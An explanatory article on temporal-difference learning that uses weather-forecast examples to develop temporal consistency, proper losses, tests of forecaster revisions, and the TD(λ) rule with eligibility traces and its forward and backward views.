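# Temporal-Difference Learning: Training Predictions Toward Later Predictions

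## Predicting one event at several times

Temporal-difference learning (TD learning) is a way of learning to predict in which the learner corrects an earlier prediction of an event by comparing it with a later prediction of the same event. The more familiar method is to wait and compare the prediction with what happened. Most people encounter TD learning in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from rewards, but the idea is more general, and the standard illustration involves no rewards.

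In *Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences* (1988), Sutton introduced the example of a weather forecaster who states every day of the week how likely it is to rain on Saturday. The forecast is 50% on Monday and 75% on Tuesday.

A learner that goes by outcomes can do nothing with this until Saturday. If it rains, the learner raises its forecast for days that look like Monday, and if Saturday stays dry, it lowers it. A TD learner acts on Tuesday. The forecast has gone up overnight, so the learner raises its forecast for days that look like Monday, whatever Saturday brings. (Monday's published 50% stands in either case. The change is to the rule that will produce forecasts in later weeks.)

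Suppose each learner moves its old forecast a tenth of the way toward whatever it learns from. The TD learner goes from 50% to 52.5%. The outcome-based learner goes to 55% after a wet Saturday and to 45% after a dry one. If 75% was the right chance on Tuesday, the outcome-based learner ends at 55% in three such weeks out of four and at 45% in the other, which also averages 52.5%. If 75% was wrong, the outcome-based learner's average differs from 52.5%, and the TD learner has moved toward a mistaken forecast.

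The TD learner continues this way through the week, correcting Tuesday's forecast toward Wednesday's, then Wednesday's toward Thursday's. Friday's forecast is the last, so the learner corrects it toward Saturday's actual weather. TD learning therefore uses the actual outcome only to correct the last forecast.

### Which problems have this shape

Predicting Saturday's rain is what Sutton calls a multi-step prediction problem. The learner finds out whether its prediction was right only after more than one step, and it receives partial evidence at each step in between. In a single-step problem, all the evidence about a prediction arrives at once. A forecaster who each day predicts only the next day's weather has a single-step problem, provided no new observations come in overnight. There is no later forecast to learn from, so a TD method cannot differ from an outcome-based one.

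Sutton argued that multi-step problems are the usual kind in practice. A forecast of next year's economy can be checked gradually as the year's figures come out. Predictions about an election change with each new poll, and predictions about a chess game change with each move. A baseball batter guesses whether a pitch will be a strike and revises the guess while the ball is in the air. Researchers usually treated speech recognition as matching complete recordings to labels, but Sutton included it because a listener hears a word over time and revises their guess along the way. He gives examples rather than a count, so "usual" is his judgement, though it is hard to think of a forecast about public affairs that does not fit the description.

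The successive predictions have to concern the same event. Sutton's example of a failure is a forecaster who predicts each day whether it will rain exactly one week later. Monday's forecast is about next Monday and Tuesday's is about next Tuesday, so there is no reason why the first should resemble the second. The forecaster can fix this by making seven forecasts each day, for one to seven days ahead. Monday's seven-day forecast, Tuesday's six-day forecast and so on down to Sunday's one-day forecast then all concern rain on the same Monday, and the forecaster can use each to correct the one before it.

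The wording of a question can also determine whether predictions made at different times are about the same event. "Will the central bank cut rates by December?" refers to the same event whether someone asks it in March or in June, but "Will the central bank cut rates within six months?" refers to a different event each time because the deadline moves.

### Notation and the ordinary update

Sutton writes one stretch of experience as a sequence

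x_1, x_2, …, x_m, z

Each x_t is a list of numbers that the learner observes at step t, such as that day's barometer reading and cloud cover. The *outcome* z is what finally happens, written as a number, here 1 if it rains on Saturday and 0 if it does not. The *prediction* P_t is the learner's estimate, at step t, of the expected outcome, which is the average of z over many sequences that have reached the same point. Since z is 1 or 0, that average is the probability of rain. In the example, P_1 = 0.5 and P_2 = 0.75.

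The *state* at a given step is all the information that the prediction at that step is based on. In Sutton's set-up this is x_t alone, but x_t can include earlier readings if the learner needs them.

A process has the *Markov property* if, given the present state, earlier states don't improve predictions of the future. A state that holds only today's barometer reading probably lacks this property, because the same reading can occur while the pressure is rising or falling, and the two cases can lead to very different weather on Saturday. Adding yesterday's reading brings the state closer to having the property.

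A program computes its predictions from adjustable numbers called *parameters*. Sutton calls them weights and writes them together as w. The *gradient* of P_t, written ∇_w P_t, lists for each parameter how fast the prediction changes as that parameter changes. The *learning rate* α is a small positive number that scales each correction.

With these in hand, the ordinary supervised update for step t is

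Δw_t = α (z − P_t) ∇_w P_t

The term in brackets is the error, which is positive when the prediction was too low. The gradient distributes that error over the parameters in proportion to their influence on the prediction. After the sequence ends, the learner adds up the corrections for all m steps and changes w once.

For example, a program might forecast rain as a weighted sum of two numbers, a constant 1 and the cloud cover on a scale from 0 to 1, with weights 0.3 and 0.4. On a Monday with half the sky covered, it forecasts 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.5. The gradient of a weighted sum with respect to its weights is the list of inputs, here (1, 0.5). Saturday turns out wet, so the error is 0.5, and with α = 0.1 Monday's correction adds 0.05 to the first weight and 0.025 to the second. Monday's correction alone raises the forecast for a half-covered Monday to 0.5625.

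The forecast for a fully overcast Monday also rises, from 0.7 to 0.775, although the learner has seen no such day. With *function approximation*, the program computes its predictions from shared parameters, so correcting one prediction changes others. A program that kept a separate number for every state would avoid these side effects, but it would learn nothing about states it had never visited. For weighted sums, the update is called the Widrow-Hoff rule, which dates from 1960. Neural networks use the same formula, but the gradient is more complicated to compute.

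An update moves a prediction toward a number called the *target*. In the supervised update, the target is z for both Monday's and Friday's forecasts. In reinforcement learning, this is called the *Monte Carlo target*. The name comes from Monte Carlo methods, which the textbook chapter *Temporal-Difference Learning* describes as waiting for the actual result that follows a state and then using it as the target for that state.

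Every correction depends on z, so the learner has to store the week's observations and predictions until Saturday and then do all the arithmetic at once. In its simplest form, TD learning replaces z with the next prediction, P_{t+1}, which is available a day later.

### The version with rewards

Most of the literature on TD learning uses the vocabulary of reinforcement learning, so it is worth seeing how the two fit together. There, a program passes through states S_t and receives a number after each step, the reward R_{t+1}. It tries to predict the *return*, the sum of all the rewards still to come:

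G_t = R_{t+1} + γ R_{t+2} + γ² R_{t+3} + …

The *discount factor* γ lies between 0 and 1, and when it is below 1, distant rewards count for less than near ones. The *value* of a state, V(S_t), is the predicted return from that state. The McGill University lecture slides *Sequential decision making* (2022) give two possible targets for this prediction. The Monte Carlo target is the actual return, G_t. The TD target estimates the return as R_{t+1} + γV(S_{t+1}), the reward just received plus the discounted value of the next state.

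Forecasting a single event is the special case in which every reward before the end is zero, the last reward is z, and γ = 1. Monday's return is then 0 + 0 + 0 + 0 + z = z, and every other day's return is also z. The value of Monday's state is the expected outcome, so V(S_1) is P_1. Before the final step, the reward is zero and the discount is 1, so the TD target is P_{t+1}. On the final step, the reward is z and nothing follows it, so the target is z.

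Without the condition on γ, the value of a state would depend on how far off the rain is as well as how likely it is. Suppose γ were 0.9 and rain on Saturday were certain. The reward arrives on the fifth step after Monday's forecast, so the value of Monday's state would be 0.9⁴, or about 0.66, rather than the correct forecast of 1.

Sutton extended the method from predicting one final outcome to predicting sums. He started with quantities that build up along the way, such as the total delay of a packet in a telecommunications network, and then moved to discounted sums for processes that may never stop. His example of a discounted sum is the total return on a company's shares. The total keeps changing as long as the company stays in business, and it is infinite if the company earns money every year forever. Discounting is the usual way to avoid an infinite total. Predicting rain on a given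 Saturday doesn't require discounting, because the sequence ends on Saturday.

### Where the idea came from

The earliest known program to learn in this way played checkers on an IBM 704 computer, and Arthur Samuel described it in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959). The program scored a board position by adding up weighted features, such as the advantage in pieces, and chose its moves by searching several moves ahead and scoring the resulting positions. Samuel wanted the program to improve the weights by itself, but the only measure of how well it was doing was the scoring formula he wanted to improve.

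His way out was to notice that the quality of the formula matters less the further ahead the program searches. So the program saved its score for a position, and after the next pair of moves it compared that score with one it obtained by searching ahead from the new position. Samuel called the difference delta, and the program used it to adjust the weights, so that the score of a position would come to resemble the score further down the line. A perfect system of this sort, he wrote, would be "the equivalent of always looking ahead to the end of the game." Samuel's later score had two advantages over the earlier one: the game had moved on, and the program had put more computation into it. (He did not, however, tie the chain of scores to a fixed value for a won or lost game, as Sutton later did.)

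Richard Sutton worked on the same idea in his 1984 thesis, *Temporal Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning*, at the University of Massachusetts. Credit assignment is the problem of working out which earlier steps deserve credit or blame for a later result. The thesis contains a learning rule called the Adaptive Heuristic Critic for predicting discounted sums like the one above.

By the time of the 1988 paper, several learning systems had used methods of this family and performed well, but no theory explained how or why. Sutton attributed this partly to researchers having always studied the methods as parts of larger systems, usually *control* systems, which also choose actions. In a game-playing system, for example, better predictions change the moves, which changes the games that the predictions are learned from. Because prediction and action choice affect each other, it is hard to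 analyze either one exactly.

Sutton therefore dropped control and kept prediction. His learner watches a process and predicts its outcome, which need not be a reward or a goal. In a board game, he suggests, it could be the number of pieces left at the end. This simplification allowed him to prove the first convergence results for TD methods. It also makes his paper a good fit for forecasting, at least where the forecaster can't influence the event, as with the weather.

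Sutton himself asked how a learner could do better by training on a later prediction, which may be biased or wrong, than on the outcome it is trying to predict. Part of the answer is that the outcome is a poor measure of a probability. Saturday is either wet or dry, so z is 1 or 0, and neither is the chance of rain as it stood on Monday. Nobody ever observes that chance, but Saturday's weather and Tuesday's forecast can each stand in for it. Tuesday's forecast uses one more day of evidence than Monday's, but it comes from the same forecaster and includes any mistakes that forecaster has not yet corrected.

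## What agreement between successive predictions establishes

Training Monday's forecast toward Tuesday's makes sense only if the two ought to agree in some way. They need not be equal, because Tuesday brings evidence that Monday lacked. But Monday's forecast should equal the average of the forecasts that might follow it on Tuesday, weighted by how likely each one is. This condition is *temporal consistency*, also known as the martingale property (a martingale is a sequence in which the expected next value always equals the present one). With s_t for the state at step t, it reads

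P_t = E[ P_{t+1} | s_t ]

The right-hand side is the average of the next prediction over everything that can follow s_t.

### Why correct predictions satisfy the condition

Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, work through an example that is easy to restate in terms of weather. Suppose it rains on half of all Saturdays, and a barometer gives one reading a day that points to either rain or dry weather. Each reading is right three times out of four, and an error one day doesn't make an error the next day more likely.

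If Monday's reading indicates rain, the chance of rain is 75%. Tuesday's reading also indicates rain with probability 0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.625, in which case the chance rises to 90%. If Tuesday's reading indicates no rain, the two readings cancel out and the chance returns to 50%. The average of Tuesday's possible forecasts is 0.625 × 0.9 + 0.375 × 0.5 = 0.75, which equals Monday's forecast.

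The general proof uses the law of iterated expectations: averaging within groups, and then averaging the groups in proportion to their size, gives the overall average. For a yes/no event, the correct prediction in state s_t is p(z = 1 | s_t). Summing over all the states that can come next,

E[ P_{t+1} | s_t ] = Σ p(s_{t+1} | s_t) · p(z = 1 | s_{t+1})

= Σ p(s_{t+1} | s_t) · p(z = 1 | s_{t+1}, s_t)

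= Σ p(z = 1 and s_{t+1} | s_t)

= p(z = 1 | s_t) = P_t

The second line assumes the Markov property. *Incremental Sequence Classification with Temporal Consistency* (Maystre, Barello and colleagues, 2025) states the same identity for programs that classify a text while reading it. It meets the assumption by defining the state as all the text read so far, so each state contains the earlier ones.

The condition constrains only the average of the next prediction, so correct predictions can still change sharply when new information arrives. Suppose someone estimates the probability that two fair coin tosses will both land heads. The estimate starts at 25%, then moves to 50% if the first toss is heads or 0% if it is tails, and these two values average 25%.

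Rises and falls don't have to be equally common either. Augenblick and Rabin imagine a politician who will win an election unless he commits a gaffe before it. If the chance of a gaffe is 5% a week and ten weeks remain, the correct forecast is about 60%. Each week, the forecast has a 95% chance of rising, at first by about three points, and a 5% chance of falling to zero. A forecast that rises for weeks can therefore be consistent.

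How much a forecast should change also depends on when new information arrives. Foster and Stine (2021), in *Threshold Martingales and the Evolution of Forecasts*, use the martingale as the standard for how forecasts should evolve. In their example, a five-point lead early in a game is much weaker evidence of who will win than the same lead near the end.

### Stability, calibration and accuracy

A forecast is stable if it changes little from one day to the next. *Forking-Sequences* (Potosnak, Wolff and colleagues, 2025) treats stability as a goal alongside accuracy, because erratic revisions undermine trust and disrupt planning. Part of the method is to average the forecasts a model makes for the same date on successive days.

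Suppose a forecaster's correct forecasts are 50% on Monday and 75% on Tuesday, but the forecaster publishes the average of the latest two. The published forecast for Tuesday is 62.5%. Wednesday's correct forecast will on average be 75%, so Wednesday's published forecast will be too, and anyone who knows the method can foresee a rise of 12.5 points. Averaging has made the forecasts more stable but less consistent. It can still be worthwhile if the individual forecasts contain noise. Potosnak and colleagues found that averaging greatly reduced revisions and slightly improved accuracy.

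Their paper also shows that the condition applies to forecasts of probabilities and averages, but not to forecasts of a limit, such as the 25 degrees in "there is a 90% chance that the temperature will stay below 25 degrees." As the day approaches and the uncertainty shrinks, such an upper limit should tend to fall and a lower limit should tend to rise. They therefore measured revisions only for the median, the value that the temperature is as likely to exceed as not.

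A forecaster is calibrated if the events it calls 80% likely happen 80% of the time. *Calibrated Probability Forecast Sequences and Measure-Valued Martingales* (2026) points out that nobody can judge the calibration of a single forecast, because there is only one outcome to compare it with.

Calibration doesn't guarantee consistency. Augenblick and Rabin describe a person who forgets all evidence except the latest signal. With the barometer, she says 75% whenever the day's reading points to rain and 25% whenever it doesn't, and she is calibrated on every day of the week. But after she has said 75% on Monday, her forecast for Tuesday will average 0.625 × 0.75 + 0.375 × 0.25, or about 56%, rather than the 75% that consistency requires. Maystre and colleagues write that any calibrated model should be temporally consistent, but this is true only in a stricter sense of "calibrated," where each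 prediction is right given everything observed so far. A forecaster can also be consistent without being calibrated, for example by saying 30% every day in a place where it rains on half of all Saturdays.

Accuracy is how close forecasts come to the outcomes. One common measure, the Brier score, is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, so lower is better. A forecaster who always states the base rate, here 50%, is consistent and calibrated but scores 0.25. The forgetful forecaster is inconsistent but scores about 0.19. Someone who uses both readings correctly scores 0.15 on Tuesday.

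(Temporal consistency is also different from logical consistency between questions, such as forecasts of rain and of no rain adding up to 100%.)

### What the condition leaves open

If a program predicts 30% in every state, its next prediction always equals its present one. The *TD error*, the next prediction minus the present one, is then always zero, so the program never changes its predictions if it learns only from TD errors. The same is true of a program that always predicts 0% or 99%.

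Predictions that change over time can also be consistent but useless. A program that is supposed to forecast rain on Saturday but gives correct forecasts for Sunday is consistent from Monday to Friday. Only a comparison with Saturday's weather can reveal the error. The base-rate forecaster's fault is harder to detect because its 50% forecast matches the outcomes on average. Finding it requires checking the forecasts separately for days when the barometer pointed to rain and days when it did not.

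Sutton explains that Samuel's checkers program was vulnerable to this problem because no position had a value fixed in advance and the program never corrected its score for the last position. Samuel pointed out that a formula giving every position the same score would satisfy the procedure. To discourage such formulas, he included a term for the advantage in pieces that the program could not change. Sutton observed that this made useless formulas less likely but did not rule them out, because the adjustable terms could cancel the fixed one.

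Samuel reported that the program sometimes got worse during long sessions of play against itself. He could get it improving again by setting its largest weight back to zero. He thought this jolted the program out of a local optimum, a set of weights that no small change improves. Sutton suggested that the program may instead have settled on formulas whose scores changed little during a game but had little to do with who was winning. One would expect this failure without a fixed final value, but Sutton did not test the idea.

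According to Sutton, Samuel's program nevertheless became strong enough to rival human checkers masters. In 1986, Christensen and Korf also had promising early results with a simplified version of Samuel's procedure that did not constrain the evaluations of final positions. Sutton concluded that such a constraint may be critical to good theory but is apparently "not strictly necessary to obtain good performance." Samuel's fixed term may have partly served the same purpose, since the player with more pieces is usually winning.

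### How the final prediction determines the earlier ones

If successive predictions are consistent, the last one determines all the others. Suppose Friday's forecast is correct in every possible state. Thursday's forecast in each state must equal the average of the Friday forecasts that can follow it, so it has only one possible value. Thursday's forecasts determine Wednesday's in the same way, and so on back to Monday. Errors also carry back, so if every Friday forecast is ten points too high, every earlier forecast is also ten points too high.

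A board game has no fixed last step, and the same position can occur more than once, so it isn't always possible to work backward day by day. Maystre and colleagues give a calculation that covers this case. They put the probabilities of moving from each state to each other state in a table Q, and the probabilities of moving from each state straight to each final outcome in a table R. Starting with any predictions P_0, they repeat the step

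P_{i+1} = Q P_i + R

The predictions provably converge to the correct probabilities from any starting point, as long as the process can reach an outcome from every state.

Suppose a game has two positions. From position A, the player loses half the time and moves to B half the time. From B, the player wins half the time and moves to A half the time. Starting from a prediction of 0.9 for both positions, the first round of updates gives 0.45 for A and 0.95 for B, the second gives 0.475 and 0.725, and the third gives 0.3625 and 0.7375. The predictions approach 1/3 and 2/3, the true chances of winning. If A always led to B and B always led to A, no game would ever end, and predictions of 0.9 for both positions would agree with each other and never change.

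When games do end, only one solution is possible. If there were two, their difference at any state would be the average of their differences at the possible next states, and it would be zero once a game was won or lost. At the state where they differ most, the average can equal the largest difference only if every possible next state has that same difference, and the same must then hold for the states after those. But some path leads to a finished game, where the difference is zero, so the largest difference must also be zero.

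A learner usually doesn't know the tables Q and R, so it has to learn from examples. Maystre and colleagues use a training penalty with one term that pulls the last prediction toward the actual outcome and others that pull each earlier prediction toward the next one. They have applied it to language models.

### Which losses lead to the average

Temporal consistency requires today's prediction to equal the probability-weighted average of the possible next predictions, but each training example shows the learner only one of them. Suppose that tomorrow's forecast will be 0.9 with probability 0.6 and 0.1 with probability 0.4. The consistent forecast today is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58. Whether training leads to this forecast depends on the *loss*, the penalty that training is designed to minimize.

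With squared error, the average loss of a forecast p is

0.6 (0.9 − p)² + 0.4 (0.1 − p)²

Setting the derivative to zero gives p = 0.58. Sutton's update has the same fixed point. At 0.58, the learner makes an upward correction proportional to 0.32 six times out of ten and a downward correction proportional to 0.48 four times out of ten, so the corrections cancel on average.

Cross-entropy, the usual loss for programs that output probabilities, is −q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p) for a prediction p and a target q. This formula is linear in q, so the average loss over many targets equals the loss for the average target, 0.58, and is lowest at p = 0.58.

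Minimizing absolute error moves today's forecast, p, to the median of tomorrow's possible forecasts rather than their average. The average loss is 0.6 |0.9 − p| + 0.4 |0.1 − p|, which is 0.384 at p = 0.58. Raising p by 0.01 from there reduces the first term by 0.006 and increases the second by 0.004, so the loss keeps falling until p reaches 0.9, where it is 0.32. If tomorrow's forecasts are right, a learner trained this way predicts 90% today for an event that will happen 58% of the time.

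A less obvious mistake is to use squared error on log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), which many programs compute before converting to a probability. The log-odds of 0.9 and 0.1 are about 2.2 and −2.2. Their weighted average is 0.44, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.61.

Squared error and cross-entropy work because they extend two *proper scoring rules*, the Brier score and the log score. Under a proper scoring rule, a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating its true belief. To use such a rule with a later prediction q as the target, the learner weights the score for the event happening by q and the score for it not happening by 1 − q. Absolute error fails even with real outcomes, since the best forecast for an event with a 58% chance would be 100%. All these calculations treat the later prediction as fixed, and letting training adjust both predictions can change the values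 they settle on.

### Testing forecasters by their revisions

When successive forecasts concern one event, a revision is the same quantity as a TD error. We can therefore use the condition to test forecasters without knowing how they made their forecasts. If the forecasts are consistent, we can't use what is known today to predict whether tomorrow's revision will on average be up or down.

Nordhaus (1987), in *Forecasting Efficiency*, tested whether earlier revisions predicted later ones in forecasts of the economy, energy consumption and oil prices. The correlation was positive in 50 of 51 tests, so one upward revision tended to precede another. A natural explanation is that the forecasters took in news gradually, as in the moving-average example.

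Augenblick and Rabin devised a test that compares how much a forecast moves with how much certainty it gains. They measure movement by the sum of the squared changes and uncertainty by P(1 − P), which is largest at 50% and zero at 0% and 100%. For one step, movement minus the fall in uncertainty is

(P_{t+1} − P_t)² − [P_t(1 − P_t) − P_{t+1}(1 − P_{t+1})] = (2P_t − 1)(P_t − P_{t+1})

The value of 2P_t − 1 is fixed at step t, and for a consistent forecaster P_t − P_{t+1} averages zero, so their product also averages zero. Expected movement therefore equals the expected fall in uncertainty. In the example with two coins, total movement is 5/16 if the first toss is heads and 1/16 if it is tails. The average is 3/16, which equals the initial uncertainty, 0.25 × 0.75.

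They applied the test to 3,408 volunteers who forecast 291 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. The volunteers' forecasts moved 20% more than the fall in uncertainty justified. People whose forecasts moved too much in the first half of a year tended to do so again in the second half, with a correlation of 0.71 among the more active forecasters. The baseball website FanGraphs uses an algorithm to update each team's chance of winning after every play, and its forecasts moved about 7% too little. On the betting exchange Betfair, movement was 1.046 times the fall in uncertainty, close to the ratio of 1 that consistency requires.

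Nordhaus's forecasters revised too slowly, whereas the volunteers revised too much. In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) found that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence, both in an experiment and in data from betting and financial markets. This may explain part of the difference. The direction of the error would then depend on how strong the forecasters' evidence is, although professional economists and volunteers also differ in other ways.

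A forecaster can pass a test of this kind without being accurate. One who ignores half the evidence but handles the rest correctly passes, as does one who always states the base rate. Each test detects only some kinds of predictable revision. Augenblick and Rabin's formula is zero whenever the present forecast is 50%, so their test would miss a forecaster who always moves from 50% to 75%. Errors in opposite directions can also cancel out. The Betfair prices came close to the right total, but they overreacted early in events and underreacted later.

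Failing the test is stronger evidence, because someone could then have improved the forecasts (in squared error, at least) using only the forecasts already made. But other possible causes need to be ruled out, such as random errors in recording forecasts, which add movement. Augenblick and Rabin calculated that, for forecasts near 50%, these errors would need a standard deviation of 13 percentage points to account for the volunteers' results, and they considered errors that large implausible.

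A forecaster may also have reasons not to state its true expectation. *Evaluating the rationality of fixed-event forecasts* (1997) considers how Nordhaus's test relates to rationality when errors in one direction are worse than errors in the other. For example, a power company that fears shortages more than surpluses might forecast more demand than it expects, then reduce this margin as the date approaches and the uncertainty shrinks. It would predictably revise its forecasts downward even if its beliefs were consistent.

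## The TD(λ) learning rule

The supervised update can't correct any forecast until the outcome is known. Sutton first rewrote the update to give the same result using only the changes from one forecast to the next. He then altered this version to get a family of new rules.

The derivation uses one example throughout. A learner estimates the probability that it will rain on Friday. Its estimates are 0.50 on Monday, 0.75 on Tuesday, 0.60 on Wednesday and 0.90 on Thursday. It rains on Friday, so the outcome is z = 1.

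### From one error to a sum of changes

Monday's forecast was too low by 0.50. After Monday the forecast rose by 0.25, fell by 0.15 and rose by 0.30, and the outcome was then 0.10 above Thursday's forecast. These four changes add up to 0.50. The same works for any sequence, however bad the forecasts, because each forecast in the middle enters the sum once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. If P_{m+1} stands for z,

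z − P_t = (P_{t+1} − P_t) + (P_{t+2} − P_{t+1}) + … + (P_{m+1} − P_m)

Each bracket on the right is a TD error. Splitting up all four forecasts' errors in this way gives a triangle of numbers:

| Forecast | Change by Tuesday | By Wednesday | By Thursday | By Friday | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday, 0.50 | +0.25 | −0.15 | +0.30 | +0.10 | 0.50 |
| Tuesday, 0.75 | | −0.15 | +0.30 | +0.10 | 0.25 |
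| Wednesday, 0.60 | | | +0.30 | +0.10 | 0.40 |
| Thursday, 0.90 | | | | +0.10 | 0.10 |

A supervised learner uses the row totals, and every row ends in Friday's column, so it has to wait until Friday. A learner can instead add up the table column by column, and each column is complete as soon as the next forecast is made. On Wednesday, for example, the forecast drops by 0.15, and the learner can immediately work out what that drop contributes to the corrections for Monday and Tuesday.

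In symbols, the weight change for the whole sequence is

Σ_t α (z − P_t) ∇_w P_t = Σ_t Σ_{k≥t} α (P_{k+1} − P_k) ∇_w P_t

= Σ_k α (P_{k+1} − P_k) Σ_{t≤k} ∇_w P_t

The first line goes along the rows and the second goes down the columns. The contribution of step t is therefore

Δw_t = α (P_{t+1} − P_t) (∇_w P_1 + ∇_w P_2 + … + ∇_w P_t)

Sutton called this rule TD(1). His Theorem 1 states that when predictions are weighted sums, TD(1) makes the same total weight change per sequence as the Widrow-Hoff rule. The algebra doesn't depend on the predictions being weighted sums, so the equality also holds for a neural network if the learner changes the weights only after the sequence ends.

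We can check this on a single weight attached to a constant input of 1, as in the cloud-cover example. The gradient for that weight is 1 every day, so the sum of gradients is 1 on Monday, 2 on Tuesday, 3 on Wednesday and 4 on Thursday. Multiplying each day's sum by its TD error and adding the results gives 0.25 − 0.30 + 0.90 + 0.40 = 1.25. The supervised rule adds the four total errors, 0.50 + 0.25 + 0.40 + 0.10, and also gets 1.25. Both rules then multiply by α.

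TD(1) computes the supervised update in a different way, but still trains every prediction toward the outcome. It uses less storage and spreads the computation over the sequence instead of leaving it until the end. If the longest possible sequence has M steps, Sutton estimated that TD(1) will often need only 1/M of the memory and computing speed that the supervised method needs, although it does slightly more arithmetic in total.

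### Fading the older predictions

Under TD(1), Friday's rain counts as fully toward correcting Monday's forecast as it does toward correcting Thursday's. Sutton's next step was to let each change count for less the older the forecast it corrects. A forecast made k steps before the latest one receives λ^k of the change, where λ is a number between 0 and 1:

Δw_t = α (P_{t+1} − P_t) Σ_{k≤t} λ^{t−k} ∇_w P_k

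This is TD(λ). Setting λ = 1 gives back TD(1). With λ = 0.5, Wednesday's drop of 0.15 counts in full against Tuesday's forecast and half as much against Monday's. The total correction for Monday's forecast is then

0.25 − 0.5 × 0.15 + 0.25 × 0.30 + 0.125 × 0.10 = 0.2625

At λ = 0, only the latest forecast receives anything, and the rule shrinks to

Δw_t = α (P_{t+1} − P_t) ∇_w P_t

TD(0) corrects Monday's forecast using only Tuesday's forecast. Using the learner's own later prediction as a target is called *bootstrapping*. For any λ below 1, the total weight change differs from the supervised update's.

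Sutton allowed that other ways of fading old predictions might suit particular problems. He chose powers of λ because the learner can then update the whole sum from its previous value. If e_t is the sum at step t, then

e_{t+1} = ∇_w P_{t+1} + λ e_t

This running sum is the *eligibility trace*. It has one number for each weight, which measures how much that weight has recently influenced the predictions and so how far the next TD error should move it. A rule that gave full credit to the last three days and none to earlier ones would need to store three separate gradients to drop the oldest.

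With λ = 0.5, the constant weight's trace is 1 on Monday, 1.5 on Tuesday, 1.75 on Wednesday and 1.875 on Thursday. A weight used only on Monday, such as one for an instrument that failed overnight, would have traces of 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125 over the same four days. The constant weight's total change, before multiplying by α, is 0.25 × 1 − 0.15 × 1.5 + 0.30 × 1.75 + 0.10 × 1.875 = 0.7375.

Learning incrementally can save a lot of memory. van Hasselt and Sutton (2015), in *Learning to Predict Independent of Span*, imagine a robot that extracts a million features every hundredth of a second and uses four bytes for each. A learner that stored all the features until the outcome would need 0.4 gigabytes for predictions that span one second and about 35 terabytes for predictions that span a day. Their incremental method needs 8 megabytes in both cases.

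This saving doesn't require TD errors. While the weights stay fixed, a supervised learner can keep two running sums, one of the gradients and one of the gradients multiplied by the predictions, and combine them when z arrives. For the constant weight in the example, the sums are 4 and 2.75, and 4z − 2.75 = 1.25, as before. van Hasselt and Sutton proved a harder version for weighted sums, in which the learner makes its corrections in sequence, each starting from the weights left by the previous one. Their derivation also produced a trace, without using TD errors. They concluded that traces come from the goal of learning long-term predictions with little computation, and that TD errors become necessary only when the learner must change its predictions before the outcome arrives.

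### The target as an average

So far, we have used each new change to correct the forecasts that came before it. We can also calculate the target for a single forecast by adding its total correction to its original value. Monday's forecast was 0.50 and its total correction at λ = 0.5 was 0.2625, so its target was 0.50 + 0.2625 = 0.7625.

That target is a weighted average of everything that came after Monday. To see this, start with P_t plus its faded changes,

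P_t + (P_{t+1} − P_t) + λ (P_{t+2} − P_{t+1}) + λ² (P_{t+3} − P_{t+2}) + …

and collect the terms for each prediction. P_t cancels. P_{t+1} appears with weight 1 and again with weight −λ, which leaves 1 − λ. P_{t+2} has weight λ − λ², or (1 − λ)λ, and so on. The outcome comes last, and nothing is subtracted from it, so it keeps all of its weight, λ^{m−t}. The target is therefore

(1 − λ) (P_{t+1} + λ P_{t+2} + … + λ^{m−t−1} P_m) + λ^{m−t} z

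and the weights add up to 1. For Monday's forecast at λ = 0.5, this gives

0.5 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.60 + 0.125 × 0.90 + 0.125 × 1 = 0.7625

which matches the first calculation. The targets for all four forecasts are:

| Forecast | λ = 0 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday, 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.7625 | 1 |
| Tuesday, 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.775 | 1 |
| Wednesday, 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 1 |
| Thursday, 0.90 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

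The choice of λ can change the direction of a correction as well as its size. Tuesday's forecast goes down at λ = 0, because Wednesday's was lower, but goes up at the other two settings. The target can also fall outside the range between the next prediction and the outcome. At λ = 0.2, Monday's target is about 0.733, below both the next prediction (0.75) and the outcome (1), because Wednesday's dip still has considerable weight and the later recovery has little.

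A learner that has the complete sequence can compute these targets backward from the end. Each target is (1 − λ) times the next prediction plus λ times the next target. Monday's target is 0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 0.775, which is again 0.7625.

You can also think of the average as a walk forward from Monday. At each later forecast, the learner stops with probability 1 − λ and takes that forecast as its target. If it never stops, it takes the outcome. The weights in the formula are the probabilities of stopping at each place. Van Hasselt and Sutton describe λ as setting the degree of trust in the later forecasts. With complete trust (λ = 0), the target is the next forecast, and with no trust (λ = 1), it is the outcome. The next section discusses which setting predicts best.

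The effect of a given λ depends on how often the learner makes a forecast. If a question resolves in 30 days and the learner makes a forecast every day with λ = 0.9, the outcome has a weight of 0.9^29, or about 5%, in the first forecast's target. If the learner makes a forecast every hour instead, there are 720 forecasts, and that weight is practically zero. To keep it near 5%, λ would have to rise to about 0.996.

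In reinforcement learning, this average is called the *λ-return*. It replaces each later prediction P_{t+n} with the rewards received over n steps plus the discounted value of the state reached. The trace then fades by a factor of γλ at each step. *Forethought and Hindsight in Credit Assignment* (2020) gives the regrouping line by line for discounted rewards with λ = 1. Researchers call the version with averaged targets the *forward view*, because computing a target means looking ahead, and the version with traces the *backward view*.

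### When the two views agree

The forward and backward views produce exactly the same total change if the weights stay fixed until the sequence ends. For the constant weight, the forward view adds up the distances from the four forecasts to their targets: 0.2625 + 0.025 + 0.35 + 0.10 = 0.7375. The trace gave the same total.

Most programs that use traces change the weights after every observation, which makes the equality only approximate (a later section covers other consequences of changing the weights mid-sequence). The gap between the two views shrinks as the learning rate does, but small learning rates slow learning. At larger rates, the ordinary trace can seriously harm learning, as *True Online Temporal-Difference Learning* (van Seijen, Mahmood and colleagues, 2015) showed with a one-state process.

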